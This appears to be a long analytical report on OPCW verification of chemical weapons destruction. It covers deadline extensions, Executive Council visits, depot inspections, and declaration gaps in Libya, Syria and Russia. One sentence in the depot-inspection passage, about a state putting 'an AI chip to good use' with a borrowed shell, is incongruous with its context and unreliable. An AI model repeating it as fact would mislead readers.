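American plants also separated neutralisation from treatment of the liquid, but handled the second step in different ways. At Newport, Indiana, the Army neutralised its VX and sent the liquid to a commercial incinerator at Port Arthur, Texas. Blue Grass eventually used the Port Arthur incinerator too. Pueblo treated the liquid with microbes on site, which left water for recycling, salts, and a sludge that went to a licensed waste facility, according to the OPCW.

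If a weapon counts as destroyed only at the end of the process, inspectors have to follow the liquid to where the process ends. At Pueblo, the reactor and the microbe tanks were on the same site. Newport and Blue Grass were each more than 1,000 kilometres from the facility in Port Arthur, Texas, so inspectors would have had to go there or rely on shipping papers and treatment records. In 2003, Russia objected to the arrangements for Aberdeen over the same question of how far inspection should follow the liquid.

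Treatment also continued after the American completion date, since Blue Grass still had its drained warheads to destroy. In both countries, "completion" meant that no declared weapon remained usable, although some contaminated material was left to be treated later.

### Extensions up to 2012

Under the Convention, a state could get more time after the original deadline of 29 April 2007 only by asking the Executive Council for an extension. The Conference would then decide on the Council's recommendation. States had to apply by 29 April 2006, and an extension could be no longer than necessary and could not run past 29 April 2012 (Asada 2014, *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

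Russia was due to destroy 1 per cent of its stockpile by April 2000, but its first plant, at Gorny, did not open until December 2002. In November 1999 it asked for an extension, blaming economic difficulties, and said it still expected to reach 20 per cent by April 2002. In 2001 it adopted a new plan to finish in 2012. According to Kelle, some of the changes were meant to satisfy conditions that the U.S. Congress had set for resuming aid to the Russian programme. The Conference then moved the 1 per cent deadline to 2003 and the 20 per cent deadline to 2007.

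The Conference of the States Parties granted most of the other extensions together in December 2006. OPCW's *Report of the Eleventh Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2006) lists them, and the table adds the results.

| State | Deadline set in December 2006 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 31 December 2008 | Finished in July 2008 |
| India | 28 April 2009 | Finished in March 2009 |
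| Libya | 31 December 2010 | Later extended to 29 April 2012, then missed with about half destroyed |
| Russia | 29 April 2012 | Missed; 60 per cent destroyed by the end of 2011 |
| United States | 29 April 2012 | Missed with 90 per cent destroyed |

Extensions came with conditions, which gave the Council some influence. The treaty required the Council to specify any extra verification it considered necessary and any action the state had to take to overcome its problems. In practice, the main condition was progress reports, which most of the states had to submit every 90 days.

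Albania never asked for an extension of its final deadline. Two days before it, Albania told the Council it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It destroyed the last of its 16 tonnes that July. Kelle writes that the Council had already found Albania in "technical non-compliance" and told it to correct this.

The United States gave much earlier warning. When it asked in April 2006 for an extension to 2012, it said that it did not expect to meet that date either, and suggested that the Council consider how to respond closer to the time. The Conference, which had no power to grant a later deadline, approved the 2012 one anyway.

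At that time, former American officials were suggesting that the United States might destroy only two-thirds of its stockpile by 2012. It destroyed nine-tenths, but the rest was at Pueblo and Blue Grass, where the plants were still under construction. Libya had a plant, but it broke down in February 2011, shortly before civil war and sanctions prevented repairs.

### The decision of December 2011

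The OPCW had known for years that the final deadline was at risk of being missed, but the treaty contained no procedure for a state that was trying to comply but running late. Asada, who took part in the last 18 months of the treaty negotiations, recalls no discussion of such a procedure. He suggests that the negotiators may have thought the provision for extensions was enough.

Article XII of the Convention lets the Conference restrict or suspend a state's rights and privileges, but only if the Council has asked the state to correct the problem and the state has failed to do so in the time allowed. The Council had made no such request and did not consider Article XII a workable option. Governments could also have tried to amend the Convention, but they chose to rely on the Conference's general powers to oversee it.

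Under OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the OPCW's Director-General would report to the Council immediately after the deadline on how much each state had destroyed and how much remained. If any of the three had missed it, these measures would apply:

- The state would finish "in the shortest time possible", with the OPCW still verifying the work and the state still paying for it.
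- It would submit a detailed plan with a planned completion date and the quantities it expected to destroy each year.
- It would report on its progress at every regular Council session and brief members in a closed meeting. It would do the same at the Conference once a year.
- The Director-General would submit separate written reports, based on independent information from the inspectors.
- The state would invite the Council's chairperson, the Director-General and a Council delegation to see its destruction programme.

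The decision contained no penalty and did not call a missed deadline a breach of the treaty. According to the decision, the delays had nothing to do with the three states' commitment to destroying their weapons. Votes were unusual at the OPCW, but OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) records that the Council had approved the text by 39 votes to 1, and the Conference adopted it by 101 to 1. Iran cast the opposing vote both times.

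In 2012, Russia planned to finish in December 2015, Libya in December 2016 and the United States in September 2023. Russia finished on 27 September 2017, 21 months later than planned and more than five years after the treaty's final deadline. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, two months earlier than planned but more than 11 years after the deadline.

### Visits by the Executive Council

Representatives of the OPCW's Executive Council began visiting before the final deadline passed. In 2006, the United States and Russia agreed to host these visits periodically, starting no later than 2008. OPCW's *Visits by Representatives of the Executive Council* (2006) describes them as a voluntary "transparency and confidence building measure", separate from the inspectors' work.

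| | Inspection at a destruction plant | Council visit |
|---|---|---|
| Who went | Trained inspectors from the Secretariat | The Council's chairperson, diplomats from the regional groups and another possessor state, and the Director-General |
| Basis for access | A right under the treaty | An invitation from the host |
| Timing | Throughout active destruction | A few days, at working plants or construction sites |
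| Main question | What has the plant destroyed, and is anything missing? | Will the state finish on time, and what is holding it up? |
| Result | Verified quantities | A factual report, which the host could comment on before the Council received it |

Between 2008 and 2012, delegations went to Shchuchye, Pochep and Kizner in Russia, and to Pueblo (twice), Umatilla and Tooele in the United States. The 2011 decision went further by directing the possessor states to issue invitations. It scheduled one visit a year, alternating between the two large programmes, with visits to Libya every second year. Delegations were also to meet senior officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

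The visit to Pueblo and Blue Grass in May 2013 shows what a delegation could learn. At Pueblo, its members heard presentations, looked inside two storage bunkers and toured the plant, which had not yet opened. Blue Grass was 67 per cent built. The Americans said that $28 billion of the whole destruction programme's $32 billion budget was already spent. When the visitors asked how confident they were about the schedule, the Americans described about 300 risks to it and said they had dealt with around 75 high-priority ones.

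The visitors could ask about budgets, contractors and political support, which inspectors had little reason to investigate, though their visits would not have helped anyone detect a missing shell. The visitors could also go to a plant years before it needed resident inspectors, which was useful in the American case because the remaining delay came mostly from building and testing the last two plants.

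### Sensible management or evasion?

Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the American position "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and accused Washington of setting a bad precedent. When it explained its vote, Iran objected that the decision did not recognise the non-compliance, report it to the United Nations, set a very limited period for finishing the work, or provide for a special conference to review progress.

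The American ambassador, Robert Mikulak, dismissed Iran's statement as a "political rant", according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Sergey Batsanov, who had led the Soviet and Russian team in the treaty negotiations, thought Iran's opposition had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons. Gharib Abadi's opening speech criticised the United States but did not mention Russia, which had far more left to destroy. These points cast doubt on Iran's motives but do not refute its legal argument. The treaty set a final date and allowed no exceptions. The American lawyer David Koplow also called his country's failure a violation in the title of a 2013 article.

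The Council answered that the decision did not give the three states unlimited time, because each had to name a completion date. But each state chose its own date, and the decision did not specify what would happen if a state missed that date too, as Russia did.

The better defence of the decision was practical. Most governments blamed the delays on technical and economic problems rather than unwillingness to disarm, as CBW Events, a specialist reporting service, noted before the treaty's 2013 review conference. Batsanov said the decision recorded that destruction had not gone as the Convention required, while encouraging the two large possessors to continue the work. The United States could not have met a very short new deadline, since Blue Grass was not due to start until 2020. If the matter had been reported to the UN Security Council, both Russia and the United States would have had a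 veto there.

Another argument for missing the deadline was safety, since the Convention tells states to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment while they destroy weapons. Asada doubts that this duty could override the deadline, and notes that the United States did not rely on it explicitly in 2011. He compares the decision with the procedures of environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which try to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. But those procedures can be tougher than the OPCW's. When Russia fell behind under the Montreal Protocol in the 1990s, the other members' response arguably included trade restrictions.

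In 2007, Kelle foresaw something like the OPCW's solution. He suggested that visits could help show that a late state had done everything possible, so that members could find it in technical non-compliance and tell it to finish quickly. He had in mind a delay of months, but the delays lasted five and 11 years. Even so, the Conference did not make the mild finding of technical non-compliance, which Albania had received over a stockpile of 16 tonnes.

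Iran therefore had a good case that the OPCW treated powerful states more gently. The decision was still probably the best way to get the weapons destroyed, because the OPCW needed the United States and Russia to cooperate and could not realistically force them to go faster. The Conference could have called the delay a breach and adopted the same reporting measures, but it might then have lost both states' support for the text.

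The planned dates also gave late states an easier standard to meet than the treaty's deadline. After Russia finished in 2017, it criticized the American delay. By then, the treaty's deadline had passed more than five years earlier. The American representative, Kenneth Ward, told the Council that his country was on track for its planned completion date, and the United States maintained that it was complying with the Convention, according to the Arms Control Association.

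### What inspectors could do about delay

Resident inspectors gave the Council reliable figures. A government that is behind schedule has a reason to overstate its progress, and Council members could use the Director-General's reports to compare its account with what inspectors had seen.

Council members could also use those figures to spot likely delays early. According to the OPCW, Russia had almost 12,000 tonnes left at the end of 2012. To finish by December 2015, it had to destroy nearly 4,000 tonnes a year, about as much as it had destroyed in 2012. In 2013, all possessor states together destroyed only 2,977 tonnes. Any Council member could therefore see, almost two years in advance, that Russia would have to speed up considerably to meet its own date.

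Inspectors at the plants could give much less warning of delays in the American programme. The United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile by the end of 2011 and still had about 9 per cent left in September 2017. For much of that time it had no large plant in operation. Inspectors continued to visit the depots and could confirm that the weapons were still there, but they could not tell from their counts whether construction at Blue Grass was on schedule.

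Inspectors had no authority over the pace of destruction, even at a working plant. They could report that a furnace had stood idle for a month, but only the possessor state could order repairs or add a night shift, and only other governments could press it to do so. Before 2012, those governments could attach conditions when the state asked for more time. After the final deadline passed, the treaty allowed no further extensions, so they had to rely on reports, visits and persuasion.

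## Where inspectors visited instead of staying

Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants, but the OPCW relied on short visits for most other chemical weapons sites. Its figures for 2011 show how much less effort the visits took.

| Type of site | Sites inspected | Inspections or rotations | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction plants | 10 | 112 | 12,278 | 1,228 |
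| Storage depots | 12 | 20 | 620 | 52 |
| Plant for abandoned weapons at Nanjing, China | 1 | 3 | 104 | 104 |
| Former production facilities | 11 | 12 | 160 | 15 |
| Sites with old weapons, made no later than 1946 | 7 | 7 | 83 | 12 |

Each plant took about 24 times as many inspector-days as each depot. Keeping five inspectors at each of the 12 depots all year would have taken 21,900 inspector-days, more than the OPCW used that year for all its inspections.

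### Counting what stays put

Depot inspections begin with a full check of the state's declaration. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors visit promptly, identify the chemicals and count the munitions and containers of each type. While they count, they use seals that would show if anyone removed stock, and they normally take the seals off when they finish.

Later inspections have the narrower aim of detecting removals. The Secretariat must choose depots so that states cannot predict exactly when inspectors will come. It gives 48 hours' notice before a team reaches the depot, or less for an urgent problem. When the team arrives, the state hands over a list of the storage buildings and the number of weapons of each type in each one. Inspectors can then count every weapon, or only those in the buildings or of the types they choose.

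The annex also restricts what the state can do between visits. The state must keep the weapons where inspectors can easily reach them, and can't remove them except to destroy them. Its staff can do maintenance but can't replace the agent or the munition bodies.

These rules keep movement at the depot to a minimum, so a stolen shell will still be missing when someone next counts. A late inspection would delay discovery of the theft, but at a destruction plant it could prevent discovery altogether.

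Inspectors don't have to count everything on each visit, because a loss missed on one visit can still be found on the next. Suppose a depot has 40 bunkers, the state has secretly emptied one, and inspectors count the contents of ten bunkers chosen at random on each visit. They have a 25 per cent chance of finding the empty bunker on the first visit and a 68 per cent chance of finding it within four.

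The 48 hours' notice is a weakness because a state could use the time to return weapons it had taken or replace them with dummies. A state gains little by taking a shell for a few weeks and putting it back, but it could put an AI chip to good use in that time. Dummies are a more serious problem because they would pass a count. The main protection against them is the right to tag and sample munitions.

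The Blue Grass depot is an example of how repeated counts worked. It had stored chemical weapons since 1944 and held about 2 per cent of the declared American stockpile, according to DVIDS (2026), the U.S. military's media service. Inspectors made their 24th systematic inspection on 26–28 October 2020, two months after the previous one, according to WTVQ's *Chemical weapons depot completes international inspection*. The 25th came almost six months later, on 21–23 April 2021, according to the Garrard Central Record.

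On both visits, inspectors accounted for every weapon in the depot and reviewed the paperwork for all munitions shipped to the destruction plant since the last inspection.

That paperwork was stronger evidence because the plant's resident inspectors checked each shipment on arrival. Without them, depot inspectors would have had only the state's word for where the munitions went. Depot inspections could therefore take little effort partly because inspectors did much more at the plants.

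Depots also became easier to inspect. By the end of 2012, 26 of the 35 declared depots had closed. The OPCW says inspections of the rest had become cheaper because the stocks were better arranged and it and the possessor states cooperated more closely.

### Abandoned weapons in China

Japan left large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War. In June 2010, the Executive Council approved the OPCW's *Arrangement for the Destruction at the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Mobile Destruction Facility* (2010), which covered a transportable plant that began work at Nanjing that October.

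Workers were destroying weapons at Nanjing, so the reasons for continuous presence at other plants applied there too, but inspectors visited only about once a quarter. In 2011 they made three visits totaling 104 inspector-days, while China and Japan reported destroying 25,974 items, or about 250 per inspector-day. At Pueblo's later rate of 300 munitions a day, a resident team of five would have covered 60 per inspector-day.

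Between visits, the OPCW relied on records and on reports from the two governments. On average, about 6,500 items went through the plant each quarter, most of them presumably with no inspector watching. The OPCW nevertheless says it had verified the destruction of all 35,681 items at Nanjing by the final inspection in June 2012. Much of that verification must have meant checking documents and remains.

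The OPCW therefore lost its independent count of weapons going in and its chance to notice a diversion as it happened. But China had good reason to make sure that Japan's weapons were gone, and officials from both countries would probably have had to cooperate to falsify the joint reports. The weapons were also more than 60 years old, which made them less attractive to anyone who wanted a usable arsenal.

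### Libya and Iraq

Libya's plant ran as a normal destruction plant until its heating unit broke down on 8 February 2011. It had destroyed nearly eight tonnes of mustard since the start of the year. About 11.5 tonnes of mustard and two less dangerous chemicals remained in the plant's temporary holding area. Civil war then prevented repairs.

Inspectors returned in November and found all the chemicals still accounted for. The breakdown had, in effect, turned the plant into a storage depot, so a later count could recover most of what inspectors had missed. Libya had also moved its mustard into new, safer containers in 2009, which probably made the count easier.

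The OPCW lost early warning. If a militia had taken a container in March, inspectors might not have found out until November, long after someone could have used or sold the agent. Inspectors also can't tell from a count of containers whether anyone has replaced their contents. And the count covered only the stock that Libya had declared, and that declaration turned out to be incomplete.

According to *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review by an outside consultant, the OPCW first used satellite images to support its work in 2011, in Libya. Such images can help inspectors plan a safe visit and may show damage to a building, but they can't show how many containers are inside.

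Iraq joined the Convention in 2009 and declared two bunkers at Al-Muthanna that held chemical weapons, mainly remnants from the 1991 war. Conditions inside were too dangerous for Iraq or the inspectors to take an inventory, so Iraq based its declaration on information from the UN Special Commission, which had inspected the country's weapons programmes in the 1990s.

The OPCW first inspected the site in 2011, by helicopter, with help from the UN mission in Iraq. Inspectors also flew over four former production facilities and checked the perimeters and the condition of the buildings. Inspecting from the air was reasonable for production facilities because damage to a factory is often visible from above.

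Inspectors in a helicopter might see a hole in a bunker's roof or signs of digging, but they can't identify an agent or count shells behind concrete. The OPCW includes the flight among its 20 depot inspections for 2011, although it provided far less assurance than a count at Blue Grass. The flight also couldn't provide a reliable starting count, which later inspectors would need to tell whether anything was missing. The hazards that kept inspectors out probably deterred thieves too, but that is a poor substitute for an inventory. At the end of 2012, Iraq and the OPCW were still looking for a way to assess the contents.

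### Syria's stockpile

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, during its civil war. Building a destruction plant there and keeping inspectors at it for years would have been extremely dangerous. OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) instead required Syria to send its mustard and the main ingredients for its nerve agents abroad by 31 December 2013, and most of its other chemicals by 5 February 2014. Syria missed both deadlines, and the last declared chemicals left in late June.

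The hurry also shortened the preparations for destruction. The verification plan was due 30 days before a plant opened instead of the usual 270, and the Council could finish its review 15 days before opening instead of 180. The Council added that its decision set no precedent.

Inside Syria, the OPCW sent teams only when it needed them, to put fewer people at risk. Trapp writes that in some cases remote monitoring and a review of recorded data replaced the continuous presence of inspectors during an operation. Teams took care to confirm that the data were authentic.

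Cameras also replaced some visits. Fighting kept inspectors away from a site near Aleppo, so Syrian personnel filmed it with sealed cameras, following the inspectors' instructions. The inspectors could authenticate where and when each image was taken, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Further progress made by the team* (2013). The images showed a long-abandoned building with heavy battle damage, which matched Syria's declaration that it had dismantled the site.

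Having Syrian staff film a site for the inspectors suited an empty building. Inspectors could tell that the camera was in the right place, but they relied on the staff to point it where they asked, and couldn't open a door or take a sample themselves. A visit was better when inspectors could wait for access, and they eventually reached a group of sites around Homs that had been inaccessible for some time. OPCW's *Syria Joint Mission Update* (2013) reports that by December 2013 inspectors had verified that Syria had destroyed all its declared unfilled munitions.

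For the chemicals, inspectors compared records from each stage of the journey. They had figures from their first inspections, movement reports, documents from loading at the Syrian port of Latakia and unloading abroad, and measurements from the destruction plants. If 20 tonnes left a depot and 19 reached the ship, the records should show that a tonne went missing between the two.

Inspectors had much weaker evidence about what the containers held. The OPCW normally samples declared chemicals on site to confirm their identity, but it postponed this until the chemicals had left Syria. At Latakia, inspectors screened only a random selection with portable spectrometers, which identify a substance by how it scatters light. If laboratory tests abroad had then found the wrong chemical in a drum, inspectors might not have been able to tell whether someone had switched it on the road or Syria's declaration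 had been false.

Inspectors resumed continuous monitoring once the most dangerous chemicals reached Italy. They watched throughout as crews at the port of Gioia Tauro moved the cargo to an American ship, the Cape Ray (OPCW, 2014), and then sailed with the ship. Two units on board neutralised the chemicals by mixing them with water and reagents and heating them. By 13 August 2014, the crew had neutralised 581 tonnes of DF, an ingredient of sarin, and was starting on 19.8 tonnes of mustard. Inspectors monitored this work continuously, according to OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014).

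The ship was unusually easy to monitor. All the material was on board at the start, and removing a drum would have required another vessel. The work took only about six weeks, so even a team of ten would have used about 420 inspector-days, or 0.7 per tonne, compared with an average of 3.3 across the OPCW's whole destruction programme.

The OPCW went back to visits at the commercial plants in Britain, Finland and the United States that destroyed other Syrian chemicals and some of the liquid waste. Its model agreement, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons at Commercial Facilities* (2014), required at least five days' notice and allowed no more than five inspectors, only during working hours. The inspections had the same aims as at any destruction plant. To cover nights and weekends, each contract could provide for cameras, sampling, and access to weighing and process data.

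The OPCW also paid for these inspections itself, since the host countries were not possessor states. The companies had contracts to destroy the chemicals and little to gain by keeping them. Much of the material was also hard to misuse by then. In Germany, a government plant disposed of about 335.5 tonnes of liquid left over from neutralising the mustard, according to OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2015). The liquid weighed 17 times as much as the original agent but was far less dangerous.

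Trapp concludes with confidence that Syria's declared chemicals were properly destroyed and that nobody diverted any. He suggests that the OPCW consider remote monitoring for routine inspections too, to save effort. His review is encouraging evidence, but the OPCW commissioned it, and he relied largely on the organization's documents and staff. He also says that he lacked the time and resources to examine all the technical methods fully.

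His conclusion doesn't cover weapons that Syria had hidden, some of which have since been found. L'Orient Today reports that an OPCW team verified that the Syrian authorities had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

### When the OPCW stayed

The Convention required continuous monitoring at possessor states' plants and has separate rules for abandoned weapons, so the OPCW wasn't free to choose between keeping inspectors on site and sending them on visits. Governments had more choice over Syria's chemicals, and their decisions there are a better guide to how much they valued inspectors' presence.

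The OPCW accepted visits at Nanjing and at the commercial plants, even though the work there also destroyed the evidence needed to verify it, which was usually the reason for inspectors to stay. The operators at those sites had little reason to divert the material, or another government was watching them. A possessor state destroying its own arsenal, by contrast, might want to keep some of it.

The danger of the material also affected whether inspectors stayed. They remained aboard the US ship carrying Syrian chemicals throughout the operation, even though the United States had no obvious reason to steal them. The cargo included mustard and hundreds of tonnes of a sarin ingredient. The operation was also short and confined to one place, so watching all of it took little effort.

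Libya and Iraq are weaker evidence about whether visits are enough, because danger kept inspectors away regardless. Danger also kept them away inside Syria, but governments could move the riskiest step elsewhere, so they took the chemicals to a ship where inspectors could stay.

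## What the inspections established and what they missed

By 7 July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons, all the stockpiles its members had declared. The figure excludes old weapons and those that one country abandoned on another's territory, many of which still need to be recovered. It also excludes any held by the four countries that have not joined the Convention. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) lists these as Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

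The declared total was 71,195 tonnes at the end of 2011, not counting Iraq, and later rose by about 1,100 tonnes, probably mostly because Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. By 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything that governments had declared.

### What "verified" means

When the OPCW calls a quantity verified, it means that its inspectors' observations, samples and waste checks supported the state's claim to have completely destroyed what it declared.

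The total is given to two decimal places but is less exact than that, since it probably rests on declared weights. If an error of 0.3 per cent could go undetected in measurements at the plants, as in the imaginary batch A, the total could be off by 217 tonnes, about eight times Libya's whole Category 1 stock. The real error is probably smaller, since errors at different plants would partly cancel out, but the OPCW gave no margin of error.

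The 51,505 tonnes that the OPCW listed as destroyed by the end of 2011 included 2.9 tonnes that three states had withdrawn for purposes the treaty allows. The list of destroyed chemicals also has an entry for "unknown agent", so the OPCW apparently counted some material without a precise identification.

### Unresolved issues

The Secretariat could record an "issue requiring further attention" when an inspection left a question open. In 2011 it did so for eight of 162 weapons-related inspections (5 per cent) and 15 of 209 industry inspections. It reported "uncertainties" separately, apparently as a more serious category, and recorded none that year.

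On 31 March 2012, 30 weapons-related inspection files were still open because of unresolved issues, compared with two industry files. Only eight weapons-related inspections had raised such issues in 2011, so most of the 30 probably dated from earlier years. Weapons issues seem to have taken much longer to settle than industry ones.

The OPCW did not publish what the issues were. A file could stay open because of a missing certificate, a disagreement over the facility agreement or a discrepancy between two weights, but only the discrepancy would suggest that agent had gone missing. The number of open files is therefore poor evidence of diversion. It does show that inspectors recorded problems and that the Secretariat kept files open while the problems were unresolved.

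### What a clean record can show

The OPCW's summary for 2011 reports no diversion of agent or munitions from a plant, and its July 2023 statement mentions none in 26 years. Neither document settles whether any occurred, because the inspectors' reports are confidential and an organisation is unlikely to mention an unproven suspicion while announcing a success. But a proven diversion would probably have become public, because the Secretariat would have had to tell the Executive Council, which includes rival governments.

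How much reassurance a clean record offers depends on how likely inspectors were to notice a diversion. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a state will divert agent, and inspectors then report nothing wrong. If *d* is the initial estimate and *p* is the chance that inspectors would detect a diversion, the remaining chance that one happened is:

*d*(1 − *p*) / [*d*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *d*)]

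| Chance that inspectors would detect a diversion | Remaining chance that one happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

At a destruction plant, the row that applies depends on the method of theft. Someone who drove away with a truckload of shells would have to get past the cameras, the vehicle searches and two counts, so one of the last two rows seems reasonable. Someone who skimmed 1 per cent from every batch would be much more likely to escape notice. The first row applies to weapons in a warehouse that no inspector visits. Decades of clean reports from the plants would not change a government's estimate for that warehouse.

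Inspectors may also have reduced the initial 10 per cent by deterring theft. Nobody can tell from the record how often this happened, because a deterred theft leaves no evidence.

### Libya's undeclared shells

When Libya joined the Convention in January 2004, it declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard in bulk, several thousand empty aerial munitions and several production facilities, according to OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors watched bulldozers crush 3,300 bombs in a week. OPCW Director-General Rogelio Pfirter said he believed the declaration was complete and comprehensive, according to Fox News' *Libya admits having mustard gas*.

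In November 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's new government declared more mustard agent and reported finding munitions that it thought were chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors visited on 17–19 January 2012. They were there to check the new declaration and help the Libyans work out whether the other material had to be declared, according to *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, an analysis from the Indian defence research institute IDSA. The inspectors determined that the munitions, mainly artillery shells, were chemical weapons, the OPCW reported.

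The additions brought Libya's Category 1 total to 26.3 tonnes, according to Arms Control Today's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. They amounted to only about 1.3 tonnes, or 5 per cent of the new total, but may have been the most useful part of the arsenal. Gaddafi's government had declared mustard in bulk containers, which an army can't fire, but had not declared artillery shells and bombs. Accounts differ on how many of these already held mustard when the new government found them. Westcott (2014) reported in *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* that by early 2014 Libya had destroyed 517 artillery projectiles, eight 250-kilogram bombs and 45 plastic tubes of mustard, many of them previously undeclared.

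Libya's destruction plant began work in October 2010, with inspectors monitoring it. They could have monitored it perfectly and still not learned of the hidden shells, because nobody brought any to the plant.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start. In April 2014, while the declared chemicals were still leaving the country, it set up a separate team to look into the gaps. The team raised 26 issues, and only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

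Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed this work. For most of 2023, it kept the full team out by refusing a visa to the team's lead technical expert, according to the U.S. State Department. In April of that year, a smaller team took samples that showed signs of several chemical warfare agents Syria had not declared.

Syrian forces attacked civilians with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syria's declared chemicals had all left the country by mid-2014, so this sarin must have come from a hidden stock or new production. Chlorine attacks, such as the one at Douma in 2018, are weaker evidence of hidden stocks because chlorine is a common industrial chemical.

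Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW investigate. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. That month they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

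Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the find confirmed that the former regime had "withheld information", according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. By September, Syria had also found a chemical used to make nerve agents and a production facility beyond the 27 it had already declared, ThePrint reported. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

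Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August 2026. The bombs were empty, so they came under Category 3 and added nothing to the 72,304 tonnes. Tonnage is a poor guide to how serious such omissions are, because a state that keeps bombs and the ability to make sarin could rebuild part of its arsenal.

Russia told the UN Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that others should examine the findings carefully. Syria's new government declared the bombs itself, which weakens that objection because the evidence does not come from the OPCW alone. The new government has a reason to discredit the old one, but that hardly explains the physical weapons.

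The search also shows how easily undeclared material can disappear. Syrian authorities reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders vanished before any inspector had sealed or counted them, and the army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because Israeli airstrikes have complicated the search for remnants.

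### Novichok and the accusations against Russia

On 4 March 2018, just over five months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another Novichok. OPCW teams confirmed the British laboratory findings in the first case and the German, French and Swedish findings in the second. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack on the Skripals, and the United States also blamed Russian security officers for poisoning Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both.

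Neither case suggests that inspectors missed something at a Russian destruction plant. The OPCW's list of agents destroyed by the end of 2011 does not include Novichoks by name. An assassin needs very little poison, and the poison used in these cases could have come from a hidden stock, old research samples or a laboratory that had made it recently.

Some Novichoks were added to the treaty's lists of chemicals only after November 2019, but states already had to declare any weapons containing them as Category 2 weapons. If Russia had a Novichok stockpile in March 1998, the declaration it made that month was incomplete, however well its destruction plants later worked.

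Before the poisonings, the U.S. State Department (2017) declined to certify that Russia was complying with the Convention. After the Skripal attack, the U.S. State Department (2018) certified that Russia was not complying. By 2024, the United States was accusing Russia of running an undeclared weapons programme and of not fully declaring its stockpile, production facilities and development facilities.

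This dispute is partly legal. Russia holds that a state must declare only facilities used "primarily for" developing chemical weapons, while the United States holds that it must declare all development and testing sites. Several laboratories and the OPCW identified the poisons, but the public evidence for a continuing programme is weaker. The United States is not a neutral judge, and some of its assessment is classified.

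The newest accusations concern Ukraine. In a statement to the Executive Council, the United States (2025) accused Russia of using munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, and said the OPCW had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front. Russia has denied breaking the treaty there, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Denies US Accusation it Violated Chemical Weapons Ban in Ukraine*. When seven governments formally asked about a broadcast in which a Russian soldier described using tear gas, Russia called the statements a "misunderstanding".

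### Success or false comfort

The inspectors were assigned to confirm that states destroyed what they had declared, and there is good evidence that the inspectors succeeded. Even the United States, which accuses Russia of hiding weapons, accepts that Russia finished destroying its declared Category 1 stockpile in 2017. Those weapons held almost 40,000 tonnes of agent that could have been used in war or stolen and sold.

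Destroying the whole declared stock also makes later cheating easier to prove. While a state is still destroying its weapons, it can explain a stray shell as part of the stock awaiting destruction. Once it has finished, it no longer has that excuse, though the treaty still allows it small quantities of agent for purposes such as research.

The criticism that inspections give false comfort applies best to Libya. Pfirter vouched for a declaration that his inspectors could not fully check, and seven years later it proved incomplete. CBS News noted in 2011 that Libya had appeared to be meeting its obligations until the hidden weapons were found. A government that took the steady progress at Libya's plant as proof of disarmament would have overlooked the hidden weapons, which were the ones that mattered most in a war.

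The charge is much weaker for Syria. The OPCW had submitted 152 monthly reports on the country by May 2026, and consistently warned that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. Governments knew about the problem, even if they didn't know where the weapons were.

Any member of the Convention can request a challenge inspection to look for undeclared weapons, but according to the OPCW, none had done so by the end of 2011. The OPCW's only challenge inspection that year was an exercise, for which 25 inspectors went to an industrial site in Thailand. The American government says it prefers to try diplomacy before requesting an inspection. FDD (2026), an American policy group that favours a tougher line, complains that member states have still not opened a formal OPCW investigation into Russia.

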